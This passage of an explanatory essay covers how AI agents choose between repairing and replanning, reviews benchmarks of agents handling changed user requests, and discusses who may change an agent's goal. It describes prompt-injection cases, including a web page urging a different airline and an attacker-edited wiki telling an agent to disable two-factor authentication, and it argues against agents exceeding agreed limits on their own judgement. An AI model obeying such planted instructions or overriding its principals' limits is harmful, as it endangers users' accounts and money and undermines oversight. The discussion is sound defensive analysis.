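Fox and colleagues found that repair preserved more of the old plan than replanning did and produced new plans more efficiently. In DriverLog-Time, one of their test domains, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, while replanning changed 66.0%, according to Tewari. Changes to the first step are especially disruptive when people have already started preparing for it. But Tewari also cites a proof by Nebel and Koehler that, in the worst case, reusing a plan is no more efficient than planning from scratch.

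Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, made a similar comparison for travel agents. They took itineraries that a traveller had accepted and made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable, while the traveller's requirements stayed the same. In 500 cases one thing went wrong, and 125 of these had no solution. In another 200 cases, two or three things went wrong at once, and all of these had a solution. They tested three methods:

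- Full replanning: a language model extracts the requirements from the request, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds an itinerary without using the old one.
- Hierarchical repair: IPyHOPPER, a planning program with no language model, replaces the affected part of the plan and moves up to larger parts if that fails. It is one of the classical methods covered by *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025).
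- Local editing: a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items in the old itinerary.

The table gives results with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model. For single disruptions, recognising that a case has no solution counts as success. The share of the itinerary kept is measured only for successful repairs.

| Method | Success, one disruption | Success, several | Itinerary kept, one disruption | Itinerary kept, several |
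|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% | 86% |

No method was best at everything. Full replanning with Gemini had the highest success rate in cases with several disruptions, but with two other language models its rate fell to 85.5% and 84.0%, below that of hierarchical repair. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of those two models, full replanning solved 338 of the 375 solvable single-disruption cases and local editing solved 318. But full replanning recognised only 85 of the 125 impossible cases as impossible, while local editing recognised all of them.

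Smaller changes sometimes took more computation to find. Local editing with Gemini typically changed one item, while full replanning changed between six and seven, but local editing used about 23,500 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per single disruption and replanning used about 1,400. Hierarchical repair used no tokens and usually finished within seconds, but it reached its five-minute limit in 12 of the 200 cases with several disruptions.

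Yuan and colleagues note that the methods also differed in their feedback, search restrictions and budgets, so these differences do not come only from how much each method tried to change. The replanner had no reason to keep the old bookings, and it might have kept more than 65% if it had preferred them among otherwise equal options. The measure also counts every item equally, although changing a non-refundable hotel usually matters more than changing a museum visit.

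Replanning also had mixed effects on agents that use websites. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested three small models from 2025 on 104 tasks on live sites. When an agent failed, it judged whether its plan could be saved, then either continued from the last successful step or started again. With one round of this, gpt-5-nano, the study's main model, completed substantially more tasks and subgoals, but gemini-flash-2.5 gained little. The study compared this with stopping after the first attempt, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt rather than from replanning.

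The revised plans also matched human-written plans less closely. For plans in ordinary language, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. For plans in a formal planning language, it fell from 67.7% to 59.0%, and missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This may not mean that the plans were worse. An agent that continued an old plan was instructed to list only the remaining steps, so completed steps could be counted as missing. An agent also shouldn't keep a plan that doesn't work just because it resembles a human one. Still, a new plan can't fix every failure. Even with human-written plans, gpt-5-nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks, because it often failed to turn a correct step into the right clicks.

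### A threshold for repairing, replanning or abandoning

Tewari's model, from November 2026, attempts a general rule for choosing between these responses. Suppose a disruption breaks part of a plan with $n$ remaining actions. The damage depth $d$ is the share of those actions that the agent must at least recheck, from 0 for none to 1 for all of them. The payoffs are:

$$U_{\text{repair}}(d) = V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d)$$

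$$U_{\text{replan}} = V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P$$

$$U_{\text{abandon}} = W$$

Here $V$ is the value of the best plan still available, and $\Delta(d)$ is how far the repaired plan falls short of it. Computing a repair costs $c_R(d)$, and computing a new plan costs $c_P$. The distance from the old plan is $n\,\delta_R(d)$ after a repair and $n\,\delta_P$ after replanning. The stability price $\sigma$ is the cost per unit of distance to people or agents who rely on the old plan. The outside option $W$ is what the agent gets by giving up, which can include handing the problem to a person.

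The value of repairing a plan falls as the damage grows, while the value of replanning stays the same. So there is usually a level of damage below which the agent should repair the plan and above which it should replan, or abandon the goal if even a new plan is worth less than $W$.

Tewari's baseline sets $n = 30$, $V = 40$, $c_P = 3$ and $W = 20$, with $\delta_P = 0.8$, $\delta_R(d) = 0.25d$, $c_R(d) = 6d^{1.2}$ and $\Delta(d) = 8d^{1.5}$. Repair and replanning are equally good when

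$$6d^{1.2} + 8d^{1.5} = 3 + 30\sigma(0.8 - 0.25d)$$

If nobody relies on the old plan, $\sigma$ is 0 and the right-hand side is 3. The solution is then $d \approx 0.32$, so the agent should repair a plan only if less than about a third of it is damaged. At a stability price of 0.25, the right-hand side becomes $9 - 1.875d$ and the threshold rises to about 0.65. The payoffs for a plan with half its actions damaged show why:

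| Stability price | Repair | Replan | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 33.6 | 31.0 | 20.0 |

The new plan is at a distance of 24 from the old one, so a penalty of 0.25 per unit of distance lowers its value by 6 points. The repaired plan is at a distance of only 3.75 and loses less than 1 point. The repaired plan is worse in itself, but it disrupts other people less.

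Abandoning the goal is never the best choice at either stability penalty, because replanning is worth at least 31 and the outside option is worth only 20. Suppose instead that the outside option is worth 30 and the stability penalty is 0.3. Replanning is then worth 29.8, slightly less than abandoning the goal. The agent should repair the plan up to a depth of about 0.69 and abandon the goal beyond that.

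The model also implies that agents will have less reason to keep their plans as planning takes less effort. If making a new plan takes no effort and nobody relies on the old one, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should replan after every disruption. With a stability price of 0.25, the threshold falls only to about 0.48.

This is a theoretical model by a single author, Tewari, who works at an investment firm. Tewari tested the main results with a separate program and found no violations in 1.6 million evaluations. That supports the mathematics but does not show that the costs of real agents follow these curves. Tewari chose the baseline numbers as illustrations and did not fit any parameters to agent data, so 0.65 is not a recommended setting.

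The travel results are broadly consistent with the model, because full replanning clearly succeeded more often than hierarchical repair only when several things went wrong and the replanner used its strongest language model. But Yuan and colleagues used different itineraries for different combinations of disruptions and did not match the itineraries for difficulty, so deeper damage may not explain the difference.

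### Estimating the damage

To use the threshold, an agent has to estimate the depth $d$, which is the fraction of the plan's steps that a failure damages, counting the failed step and every later step that depends on it. Suppose each step in a 30-step plan depends on the previous one. A failure at the first step damages all 30 steps, and a failure at the last damages one. The average is 15.5 steps, a depth of about 0.52. If the 30 steps instead form six independent chains of five, a failure damages only 3 steps on average, a depth of 0.1.

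With the baseline numbers and a stability penalty of 0.25, the agent should repair the serial plan if the failure is in the last 19 steps. If nobody relies on the plan, the agent should repair it only if the failure is in the last nine steps.

A program can count the damaged steps if the plan records which steps depend on which. If the plan is a list in ordinary language, the model has to infer the dependencies and may miss some. The count can also be too high. When the 10:40 flight sells out, the transfer, hotel and dinner all appear damaged, because they depend on the traveller reaching Berlin. But if the 13:15 flight arrives in time for all of them, only the flight has to change. The agent has to look for a replacement flight to learn this, and that search is already much of the work of repairing the plan.

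The amount of work a repair takes is also uncertain. The model assumes that slight damage takes very little work to repair, but local editing used about 17 times as many tokens as full replanning for a single disruption. If repair takes more work than replanning even for slight damage, and nobody relies on the old plan, replanning is better at every depth. The loss of quality, $\Delta(d)$, is harder to observe, because an agent normally carries out only one of the two plans. Tewari suggests occasionally producing both a repair and a new plan for the same disruption and comparing them.

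### Setting the stability price

An agent can log its own computing costs, but the stability price covers the burden on other people when a plan changes. An agent that tries only to maximise its own results would set this price to zero and might replace an approved itinerary for a tiny improvement. Tewari therefore treats the price as a policy choice for each deployment.

The agent's principals are better placed to make that choice. The traveller knows that a colleague is meeting the 10:40, and the deployer knows whether a manager has to approve every new booking. The agent may be able to infer some of this from context, but it should not decide for itself how much the colleague's wasted trip matters.

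Setting the penalty too high also causes problems. In the baseline, repair beats replanning at every depth once the penalty exceeds about 0.67, so an agent would patch its plan even if every remaining action were damaged. At still higher penalties, the agent might do better to give up.

Using the same penalty for every change is also a simplification. Moving a dinner by ten minutes and moving a flight by a day each change one action, but they affect other people very differently. Approval may also take a fixed amount of work, such as a manager rereading the whole itinerary, however little has changed. A repair and a new plan would both require this work, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it makes abandoning the goal more attractive. The model applies no penalty for plan changes when the agent abandons the goal, so the value of $W$ has to include the effects on other people,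 such as anyone left waiting at the airport.

### When to diagnose first

An agent may know that something has broken but not how badly. Boutilier's calculation concerned whether to check for a failure before relying on a condition. Diagnosis comes afterwards, when the agent knows about the disruption and has to decide whether to measure the damage before responding. Its value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{U_{\text{repair}}(d),\, U_{\text{other}}\}\right] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{repair}}(d)],\, U_{\text{other}}\}$$

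where $U_{\text{other}}$ is the better of replanning and abandoning, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the depths the agent thinks possible. The left-hand term is the expected payoff if the agent learns the depth before choosing. The right-hand term is its best expected payoff if it chooses without knowing. Diagnosis is worthwhile if the difference exceeds its cost.

Suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.1 (mild) or 0.6 (severe), and nobody relies on the old plan. With the baseline numbers, repair is worth 39.4 in the mild case and 33.0 in the severe case, an average of 36.2. Replanning is worth 37, so an agent that doesn't know the depth should replan. An agent that does know can repair in the mild case and replan in the severe one, for an average of 38.2. Diagnosing the depth is therefore worth about 1.2 points.

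At a stability price of 0.25, the same diagnosis is worth nothing, because both possible depths are below the threshold of 0.65 and the agent should repair the plan either way. Diagnosis is also worth nothing if the damage is certain to be deep enough that replanning is best. It is valuable only when the possible depths fall on both sides of the threshold.

If an airline writes that the airport will be closed until Monday, the agent can start replanning a Friday trip at once. If the airline writes only that the booking has changed, the agent should open the booking before deciding whether to replan, because the change could be a new seat or a new departure date.

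### Repeated disruptions

Some disruptions make a plan worse without making it impossible. Tewari models these as a mismatch that builds up over time and adds a small penalty at each step. If every revision also carries a fixed penalty, the agent should tolerate some mismatch and keep a plan it would not choose if it were starting afresh. Tewari also assumes that each repair adds a lasting penalty, much as quick fixes make software harder to maintain, so after enough repairs it can be better to start again. That assumption will not always hold, because a good repair can simplify a plan.

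The agent in Tewari's model tolerated more mismatch when disruptions became more frequent in 22 of 25 parameter sets, because the next disruption would soon upset a repaired plan. Schut and Wooldridge found the opposite pattern in the Tileworld, where their adaptive agent reconsidered sooner as the world changed faster. The results probably differ because the hole a Tileworld agent is heading for can disappear, which makes its plan worthless, while the old plan in Tewari's model still works but becomes less efficient. A booking agent should therefore react quickly when seats on its chosen flight are running out, but it need not rebuild the itinerary each time the price of the airport train changes by a few cents.

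## When the user changes the request

The comparisons of repair and replanning kept the traveller's request fixed while flights and hotels became unavailable. A user can also change the request while the agent is working. This is the clearest trigger, because an authorised user's message is both the change and the signal that it has happened. The agent still has to notice the change, drop the constraint it replaces, and keep the rest. Most experiments measure some of these steps better than others.

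### Kinds of revision

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, treat a request as a set of goals that the user edits. The flight request, for example, is the set $G$ = {Friday, daytime, at most €300}, and the user can edit it in three ways:

$$\text{add: } G \cup \{g\} \qquad \text{delete: } G \setminus \{g\} \qquad \text{replace: } (G \setminus \{g\}) \cup \{g'\}$$

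*DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also covers replacements that take effect only if the agent finds that a condition holds, which makes four kinds of revision. In the table, the agent has chosen the 10:40 flight at €240 but has not yet paid.

| Revision | Example message | Effect on the request | Does the 10:40 still qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | "Nonstop flights only, please." | A new constraint joins the old ones | If it is nonstop |
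| Unconditional override | "Book an overnight flight instead." | "Overnight" replaces "daytime" | No |
| Conditional override | "If an overnight flight is at least €100 cheaper, book that instead." | "Overnight" replaces "daytime" only if the condition holds | Unless an overnight flight costs €140 or less |
| Retraction | "Forget the €300 limit." | The limit disappears | Yes |

A conditional override requires the most work, because the agent has to look up the overnight fares to determine which constraint applies. If the 23:50 costs €190, it is only €50 cheaper than the 10:40, so the agent should keep the 10:40. If the 23:50 costs €130, the agent should switch to it.

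The table also suggests that ignoring a message does more harm with some kinds of revision than with others. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. They compared runs with and without a message from the user partway through, judging both against the final request. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks with it and 22 without it. When the message corrected an error in the request, most models almost never succeeded without it.

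When the user retracted a constraint, agents that never received the message did much better than they did with other changes, and receiving it mainly helped agents finish sooner. This is probably because an agent that still obeys a withdrawn constraint often reaches an acceptable answer anyway. For example, a flight under €300 still suits a traveller who has dropped that limit. A test made up only of retractions would therefore be a poor measure of whether agents read their messages.

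### Conditions set in advance

Users can also tell an agent in advance how to respond if circumstances change. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, and one part of the benchmark is called Adaptability. In its example, the user plans to view a property with a friend and tells the agent, "If she replies to suggest another property or time, update the calendar event". *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes this part more broadly, as adjusting to user updates or events that change the requirements or the relevant information.

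When the agent follows Kaida's suggestion, it changes its plan but not its goal. The user wants the same thing before and after Kaida's reply, so the agent is still following instructions in the ordinary way, but it has to adapt by doing something it would not have done without the reply. This kind of adaptation is easy because the user has already identified the trigger and chosen the response. The agent mainly has to remember the condition and recognise when it is met. It may not even need to check for a reply, because the harness adds notifications of important events to its context.

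The task would require more judgement if Kaida replied that she was ill. The instruction doesn't cover that case, so the agent would have to work out whether the user would rather go alone, postpone the viewing or make the decision themselves. A complete test would also include replies such as "See you there", after which the agent should not change the calendar.

The highest Adaptability scores in the original experiments were 42.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet with extended thinking and 40.4% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. These agents scored 62.1% and 69.2% on Execution, which tests long sequences of actions without this emphasis on change. All 14 model configurations scored lower on Adaptability than on Execution. However, the two parts contain different tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty rather than the changes.

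*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot et al., 2026) reports newer Adaptability scores in English of 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, 58.8% for GPT-5.4 and 51.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are not directly comparable with the older scores, because they come from a different harness and count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, while the older scores are success rates for single attempts. An agent with an independent 42% chance of success on each attempt would solve about 80% of tasks within three attempts, since $1 - 0.58^3 \approx 0.80$.

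Gaia2's grading program compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message or editing an event, with a list of required actions. The agent can read freely, but an unnecessary calendar edit can make it fail. This is a useful check on needless changes, but Caciolai and colleagues found that the grading also penalises harmless self-corrections. An agent that enters the wrong time and then fixes it may fail even though the calendar is now right, which is a drawback in a test of adaptability.

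### When the message arrives

The same message can require very different amounts of work depending on when it arrives. An agent that is still filling in the search form can handle "nonstop flights only" by ticking one more box, but an agent that has already chosen a flight with a stopover and entered the passenger's details has to go back to the search.

Zou and colleagues ran the agent on the initial request, then replayed that run and inserted the message 60% of the way through. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that this can be unfair, because two agents may be at different stages of the task after the same share of their steps. In DynaRev, each message instead arrives when the agent reaches a "semantic milestone", a stage that any successful attempt at the current request should reach. If the request involves a flight, the milestone could be having searched and seen the results, however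 many clicks that took.

To see how much this matters, they divided the step at which the first revision arrived by the length of a run on the initial request alone. The average was 56.8%, close to InterruptBench's 60%, but the standard deviation was 28.5 percentage points. On the median task, the earliest and latest agents were 36.4 points apart. A message sent at a fixed 60% could therefore reach one agent before it had seen any flights and another after it had picked one, so a difference in their scores might reflect only this timing.

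A language model decides when an agent has reached a milestone. When two people checked 30 of these decisions, one judged the timing right in 27 cases and the other in 23. An agent that gets stuck may also never receive the later revisions, and the constraints in those revisions then count as unsatisfied. DynaRev's overall success rate therefore depends on how far an agent gets as well as how it responds to change.

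### Noticing the change

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures how quickly agents respond to a new goal. Its 315 customer-service tasks cover banking, airlines and retail. In each task, a simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as unlocking a card and then disputing a charge. For each new goal, the benchmark separately counts the turns until the agent acknowledges it, makes a relevant tool call and achieves it. If the customer raises the goal at turn 10 and these events happen at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

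Their headline recovery rate uses only the first of these times. An agent counts as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it never achieves the goal. In a set of new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Although Claude recovered less often than GPT-4o, its overall task score was higher, at 69.9% against 59.5%. An agent that transfers a customer for a good reason also counts as having failed to recover.

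Rana and colleagues also measure redundancy, the share of tool calls that repeat an identical call within three turns or exceed a limit of two calls to the same function. In new retail tasks, this share was 89.1% for GPT-4o and 65.4% for Claude, although both recovered from nearly 90% of changes. Some of these calls are clearly wasteful, such as fetching the same transactions twice in a row. But an agent may have good reason to look up three different orders, or to check a price again after the customer changes the request.

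This design can show whether an agent noticed a new goal, but it provides little evidence of whether the agent dropped an old one. For example, a customer who asks to unlock a card and then to dispute a charge hasn't withdrawn the first request. The simulated customers also often signal the change explicitly, which makes it easier to notice.

To measure whether an agent notices each revision, DynaRev has a judging model decide whether the agent's next actions, up to three, fit the new request. The benchmark has 181 tasks on live websites, with additions and both kinds of override, and each agent gets 100 steps. The table shows this immediate response alongside two measures of the final result: the average share of constraints satisfied, and full success, which requires satisfying all of them.

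| Model | Appropriate immediate response | Constraints satisfied | Full success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.8% | 69.8% | 43.1% | 43.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.8% | 59.8% | 28.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.4% | 73.5% | 42.5% | 33.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 68.4% | 60.4% | 39.2% | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.3% | 68.1% | 36.5% | 43.8 |

The models' immediate responses were about equally good, but their success rates differed by up to 15 points. DeepSeek had the lowest rate of appropriate immediate responses and the highest rate of full success. Agents did only slightly better on a revision when their immediate response to it was good. With Gemini, agents satisfied 72.0% of a revision's constraints when they had responded well and 69.6% when they hadn't. The largest difference was for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 58.7% and 46.5%.

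One explanation is that agents often understand a revision but fail to carry it out. In one of DynaRev's examples, an agent correctly worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option acceptable, then chose the more expensive one. The measure may also miss some good responses, because an agent might sensibly finish filling in a form before turning to the new constraint, and that may take more than three actions.

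### Dropping the old constraint

An agent can acknowledge a change and still act on the old request. In one InterruptBench task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university on a map website when the user specified a different starting point. In the failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change, but the website's "From" field and the route still used the old starting point, so its answer was wrong. In the successful run, the agent edited the field and recalculated the route before answering. An old constraint can therefore persist in a website's state as well as in the conversation.

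In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on two versions of 24 tasks, such as planning a trip or reviewing expenses. In the first version, the agent has the final information from the start. In the second, it starts with one outdated item and receives an explicit correction, usually when it first uses that item. Both versions have the same final requirements and scoring, and the researchers checked that a solution based on the old information fails.

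In 360 pairs of runs, agents succeeded in 129 of the runs without a correction and 97 of the runs with one, a drop of 8.9 percentage points. The agent succeeded only without the correction in 52 pairs and only with it in 20, and the outcome was the same in the other 288. Each version was run only once per pair, so chance may account for some of the changes in both directions. The effect also varied between tasks. In one finance task, seven models went from success to failure with the correction and none went from failure to success, whereas in the three software tasks combined, seven outcomes changed to success and one to failure.

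This comparison is more informative than a success rate on changed tasks alone, because it also shows how often the same agent succeeds when nothing changes. But it mixes changes in what the user wants, such as a smaller weekend budget, with corrections of fact, such as a charger's wattage or a shop's stock level. In most tasks the correction also arrives before the agent has committed to anything, so the agent has to redo its reasoning but rarely has to undo a booking.

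Zhang, Cao and colleagues built a harder test, IntentFlux, from tasks such as coding, mathematics and database queries. Over a long conversation, the user replaces some requirements and withdraws others. The researchers kept a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade, which avoids the weakness of InterruptBench's retractions. Eight models solved 57.6% to 64.0% of 125 tasks when they received the final request in one message, but only 18.4% to 26.4% when they had to work out that request from the most heavily revised conversations.

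Long conversations can confuse models even when the request stays the same, so the researchers also ran a no-change control. The user gave the final request in the first message and then sent neutral confirmations for the same number of turns. The average task score was 0.734 in this control, 0.778 with a single message, and 0.469 in the matching conversation with revisions. Length alone therefore explains little of the loss.

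Even this doesn't prove that old requirements caused each failure. When Zhang, Cao and colleagues inspected runs in which the user had withdrawn a requirement, they found that agents often left it out of the final answer. When the user had replaced a requirement, a common error was to use the new value but put it in the wrong field of a tool call. In the flight example, the agent might enter the new departure date as the return date.

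### Keeping the constraints that still apply

A traveller who asks for a daytime flight for no more than €300, then switches to an overnight flight, presumably still has the same price limit. An agent that books an overnight flight for €350 has responded to the change but wrongly dropped that limit. A measure of recovery time would count this as a quick response, while a single pass-or-fail score would count it as a failure, just as if the agent had ignored the message.

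DynaRev can separate these errors because it links every constraint to the message that introduced or changed it. By the end of a run, agents had satisfied between 61.8% and 74.3% of the constraints in the initial request, depending on the model. They often satisfied a smaller share of the constraints from later revisions. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate fell from 63.1% for the initial request to 28.5% for the fourth and later revisions. Only the longer tasks have four or more revisions, so part of this drop may be because those tasks are harder.

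Scoring constraints separately also changes which model looks better. Claude Opus 5.5 satisfied more constraints on average than Qwen3.8-Flash but fully completed fewer tasks, because it more often met nearly all of a task's constraints but not every one. Which result matters more depends on the task. A list of hotels that omits one breakfast price may still be useful, but a flight on the wrong date is not, even if it meets every other constraint.

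We still can't tell from a final score whether an agent lost a constraint because of a revision or would have missed it anyway. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested this for added requirements by running 30 tasks both with all the requirements given at the start and with some added along the way. Across the five models, adding requirements later raised the score in 48 of the 150 pairs of runs, lowered it in 42 and made no difference in 60. GPT-6.1 Sol and Qwen scored higher with the later additions on both sources of tasks, while Claude scored lower on both.

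The changing request therefore doesn't fully explain the low success rates in DynaRev. Many of the tasks are difficult even when the user says everything at once, and an agent may benefit from receiving a long list of requirements in stages. This comparison covered only additions, which leave every earlier constraint in place, so it doesn't show how much harm overrides do. Replaced or withdrawn requirements may be harder to handle, given the large losses in IntentFlux.

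### Rewriting the request or starting again

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on some of their tasks to compare three ways an agent could handle a request that has changed several times. "Rewrite" replaces the series of messages with a single current request, "clear" removes the record of earlier actions, and "reset" also returns the browser to its starting point.

| Response to each revision | Constraints satisfied | Average steps |
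|---|---|---|
| Continue with the original messages | 64.7% | 50.3 |
| Rewrite | 71.8% | 44.9 |
| Clear | 64.8% | 53.6 |
| Clear and rewrite | 66.3% | 52.8 |
| Reset | 58.6% | 59.7 |
| Reset and rewrite | 52.5% | 61.5 |

Rewriting the request while keeping everything else worked best and reduced token use by about 18%. Resetting the browser was worse than continuing, because the agent had to repeat earlier work and sometimes ran out of steps. This is consistent with the advantage of repairing a plan when most of it still works. When the traveller adds "nonstop flights only", the agent can usually filter the existing search results. However, the experiment used only one model, and an agent with a larger step limit might lose less by starting again.

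IntentFlux provides further evidence for keeping an up-to-date request. Zhang, Cao and colleagues added a component that tracks which requirements are still active, removes conclusions based on old ones, and gives the model the current list before it answers. The average score rose from 0.367 to 0.467. A perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, still well below the 0.778 reached when the request came in a single message, so the old conversation still caused errors even when the model had the right requirements. Simpler recaps using the same amount of compute were not clearly worse than the tracker, so the detailed tracking may not explain the improvement.

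Restating the request can also distort a test. In a separate experiment with tasks such as ordering deliveries, the agent's partial-credit score was 0.103 lower when the request changed during the conversation than when the agent had the final request from the start. The gap disappeared when the simulated user repeated the complete final request near the end. A deployer may want the harness to restate the request for every user, but an evaluator who does so by accident is no longer testing whether the agent kept track of the changes.

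## When an agent should keep its goal, ask or stop

When a user edits the request, nobody doubts that the agent should follow the edit. Authority becomes a problem when the reason to change comes from somewhere else, such as a colleague's email, a web page or the agent's own discovery. One rule for these cases is that evidence may change an agent's plan, but only a principal may change its goal. The argument for this rule has three premises:

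1. A goal records what a principal wants, so it changes only when a principal decides to change it.
2. A plan is a means to the goal, and whether a means will work is a question of fact.
3. Anyone can supply a fact, but only a principal can give an order.

The agent also has to infer from evidence what its principals want, and in doing so it can easily end up deciding for them.

### Four hard cases

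**A third party's email.** Suppose a colleague in Berlin writes that Friday's meeting now starts at 14:00 and that the traveller should take an earlier flight, because the 10:40 would arrive too late. If a 7:30 flight at €260 has seats, the agent may choose it, because it is still a daytime flight under €300. The new meeting time justifies this change whether or not the colleague asked for it. If the colleague had instead told the agent to book business class for €600, without giving any new facts, the agent would have no reason to exceed the limit.

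Principals can delegate decisions, so the premise that only principals give orders needs qualifying. If the traveller has told the agent to let the colleague choose the departure time, the agent should accept the colleague's choice, but the colleague still cannot change the budget.

In a prompt injection, someone puts instructions into content that an agent will read, hoping the agent will obey them. An instruction on a web page for AI agents to book with another airline is a false trigger, and the agent should not obey it. But it does give the agent a reason to distrust the site's prices.

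Planted instructions are harder to handle when the user has told the agent to follow the page that contains them. In an example from the October 2025 *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), a user asks the agent to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, where an attacker has added instructions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. A rule that web pages have no authority doesn't cover this case, because the user gave the page authority. OpenAI says the agent should ask the user to confirm, because the added instructions conflict with ordinary security practice.

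A planted falsehood is harder still to handle, because it contains no order for the agent to refuse. After reading a fake notice that an airline has cancelled its Friday flights, the agent may change its plan while keeping its goal. The rule protects the goal from strangers but not the plan, so the agent has to check the notice with the airline.

**A goal that has become pointless.** The organisers announce on their website that they have cancelled the conference the traveller was going to attend. The 10:40 still meets every constraint, so an agent that followed the rule literally would spend €240 on a trip that probably has no purpose. The agent can instead pause, report the cancellation and ask whether to book. Pausing doesn't replace the goal, which stands until the traveller answers. If the traveller doesn't answer and seats are running out, a refundable booking keeps both options open.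 This fits OpenAI's advice that, when goals are unclear, an agent should minimise the irreversible harm a misunderstanding could cause.

An agent should tell the user about a discovery they would want to hear about, even if nobody asked it to check. Suppose it is filling in passenger details and sees that the traveller's passport expires on Thursday. It needs no authority over the goal to tell the traveller, but it would need that authority to apply for a new passport. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the version OpenAI released in October 2026, the model should check with users when it finds an opportunity they might want, and should not treat a prediction of what a user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

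The rule is most disputable when the agent is nearly certain what the user would want. If the limit is €300 and the last seat costs €301, almost any traveller would rather pay the extra euro than miss the trip. OpenAI's 2025 text allows no exception to the agreed limits, even when an exception appears to be in the user's interest. An agent that follows it will occasionally lose a seat while the traveller is asleep. But the traveller knows what the agent can spend and doesn't have to rely on its guesses. A traveller who dislikes this can give the agent some latitude beforehand, for example by allowing up to €320 if nothing cheaper is left. The operators of an underwater vehicle that is out of contact for weeks would have to give it much more latitude.

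### Ranking the sources or relying on judgement

The rule doesn't settle which principal the agent should follow when two disagree. OpenAI uses a fixed ranking, which Mowshowitz found fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec. That version adds guidance on memory and context. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences the model infers from context never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. If a traveller who usually flies in the evening asks for a daytime flight, the agent should book one.

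Anthropic's constitution for Claude leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI's document does. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules of action, says the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the difference may have grown. Both documents distinguish principals from everyone else. They differ more over how a model should weigh competing considerations than over whether it should follow instructions on a stranger's web page.

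The main advantage of a ranking is predictability. A deployer who forbids bookings above €350 needs to know that the model will follow the rule even when a user argues persuasively against it. OpenAI's 2025 text therefore bars lower-ranked content, including moral arguments and the model's own earlier messages, from influencing how the model interprets higher-ranked principles. OpenAI also says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. A model that decided for itself which instructions benefited humanity would sometimes have reason to overrule the traveller.

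But a ranking only resolves conflicts between instructions, and many hard cases involve none, such as the expiring passport, which no instruction covers. An agent can use its own judgement to handle cases that nobody foresaw, but its principals then depend on how good that judgement is, and they may not be able to predict what the agent will decide.

OpenAI's ranking itself relies on judgement at several points. Under the 2025 text, a model that finds instructions in a tool's output should:

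- ignore them if they are clearly unrelated to the task;
- follow them if the user clearly intended this and the risk is low;
- ask if the user may have intended this but the side effects could be serious;
- otherwise act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently.

The model also has to consider where the text came from. OpenAI considers an instruction file in the working directory more trustworthy than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and a random web page not trustworthy at all. OpenAI announced the current version of its Model Spec in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, where it says it wants models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

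Mowshowitz mainly criticises the new version because many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* makes a similar complaint about an earlier version. The difference between obvious and difficult cases also matters for evaluators. A test can strictly score an agent's answer about who may raise the €300 limit, because there is a definite answer. But it's unclear whether a 6:15 departure is "daytime", so a fair test would accept either reading, or a question to the traveller.

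### What asking and stopping cost

Asking and stopping are responses in their own right, and either can be the best one available. A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. After the conference is cancelled, let $q$ be the probability that the traveller still wants to go, $G$ the gain from booking if so, and $L$ the loss from booking if not. Doing nothing is worth zero. A prompt and reliable answer is then worth

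$$\min\{qG,\ (1-q)L\}$$

because it prevents whichever mistake the agent would otherwise risk. Suppose $G$ is €100, $L$ is €240 and $q$ is 0.9. Booking without asking is worth €66 on average and asking first is worth €90, so the question is worth €24. If $q$ is 0.99, the question is worth only €2.40, which may not justify interrupting someone's dinner.

Asking also takes time, and the 10:40 may sell out in the meantime. Unnecessary questions can reduce the value of necessary ones, too. OpenAI expects users who are often asked for trivial confirmations to get used to approving everything. If the traveller reads only a quarter of the agent's questions and approves the rest unread, the €24 question is worth €6.

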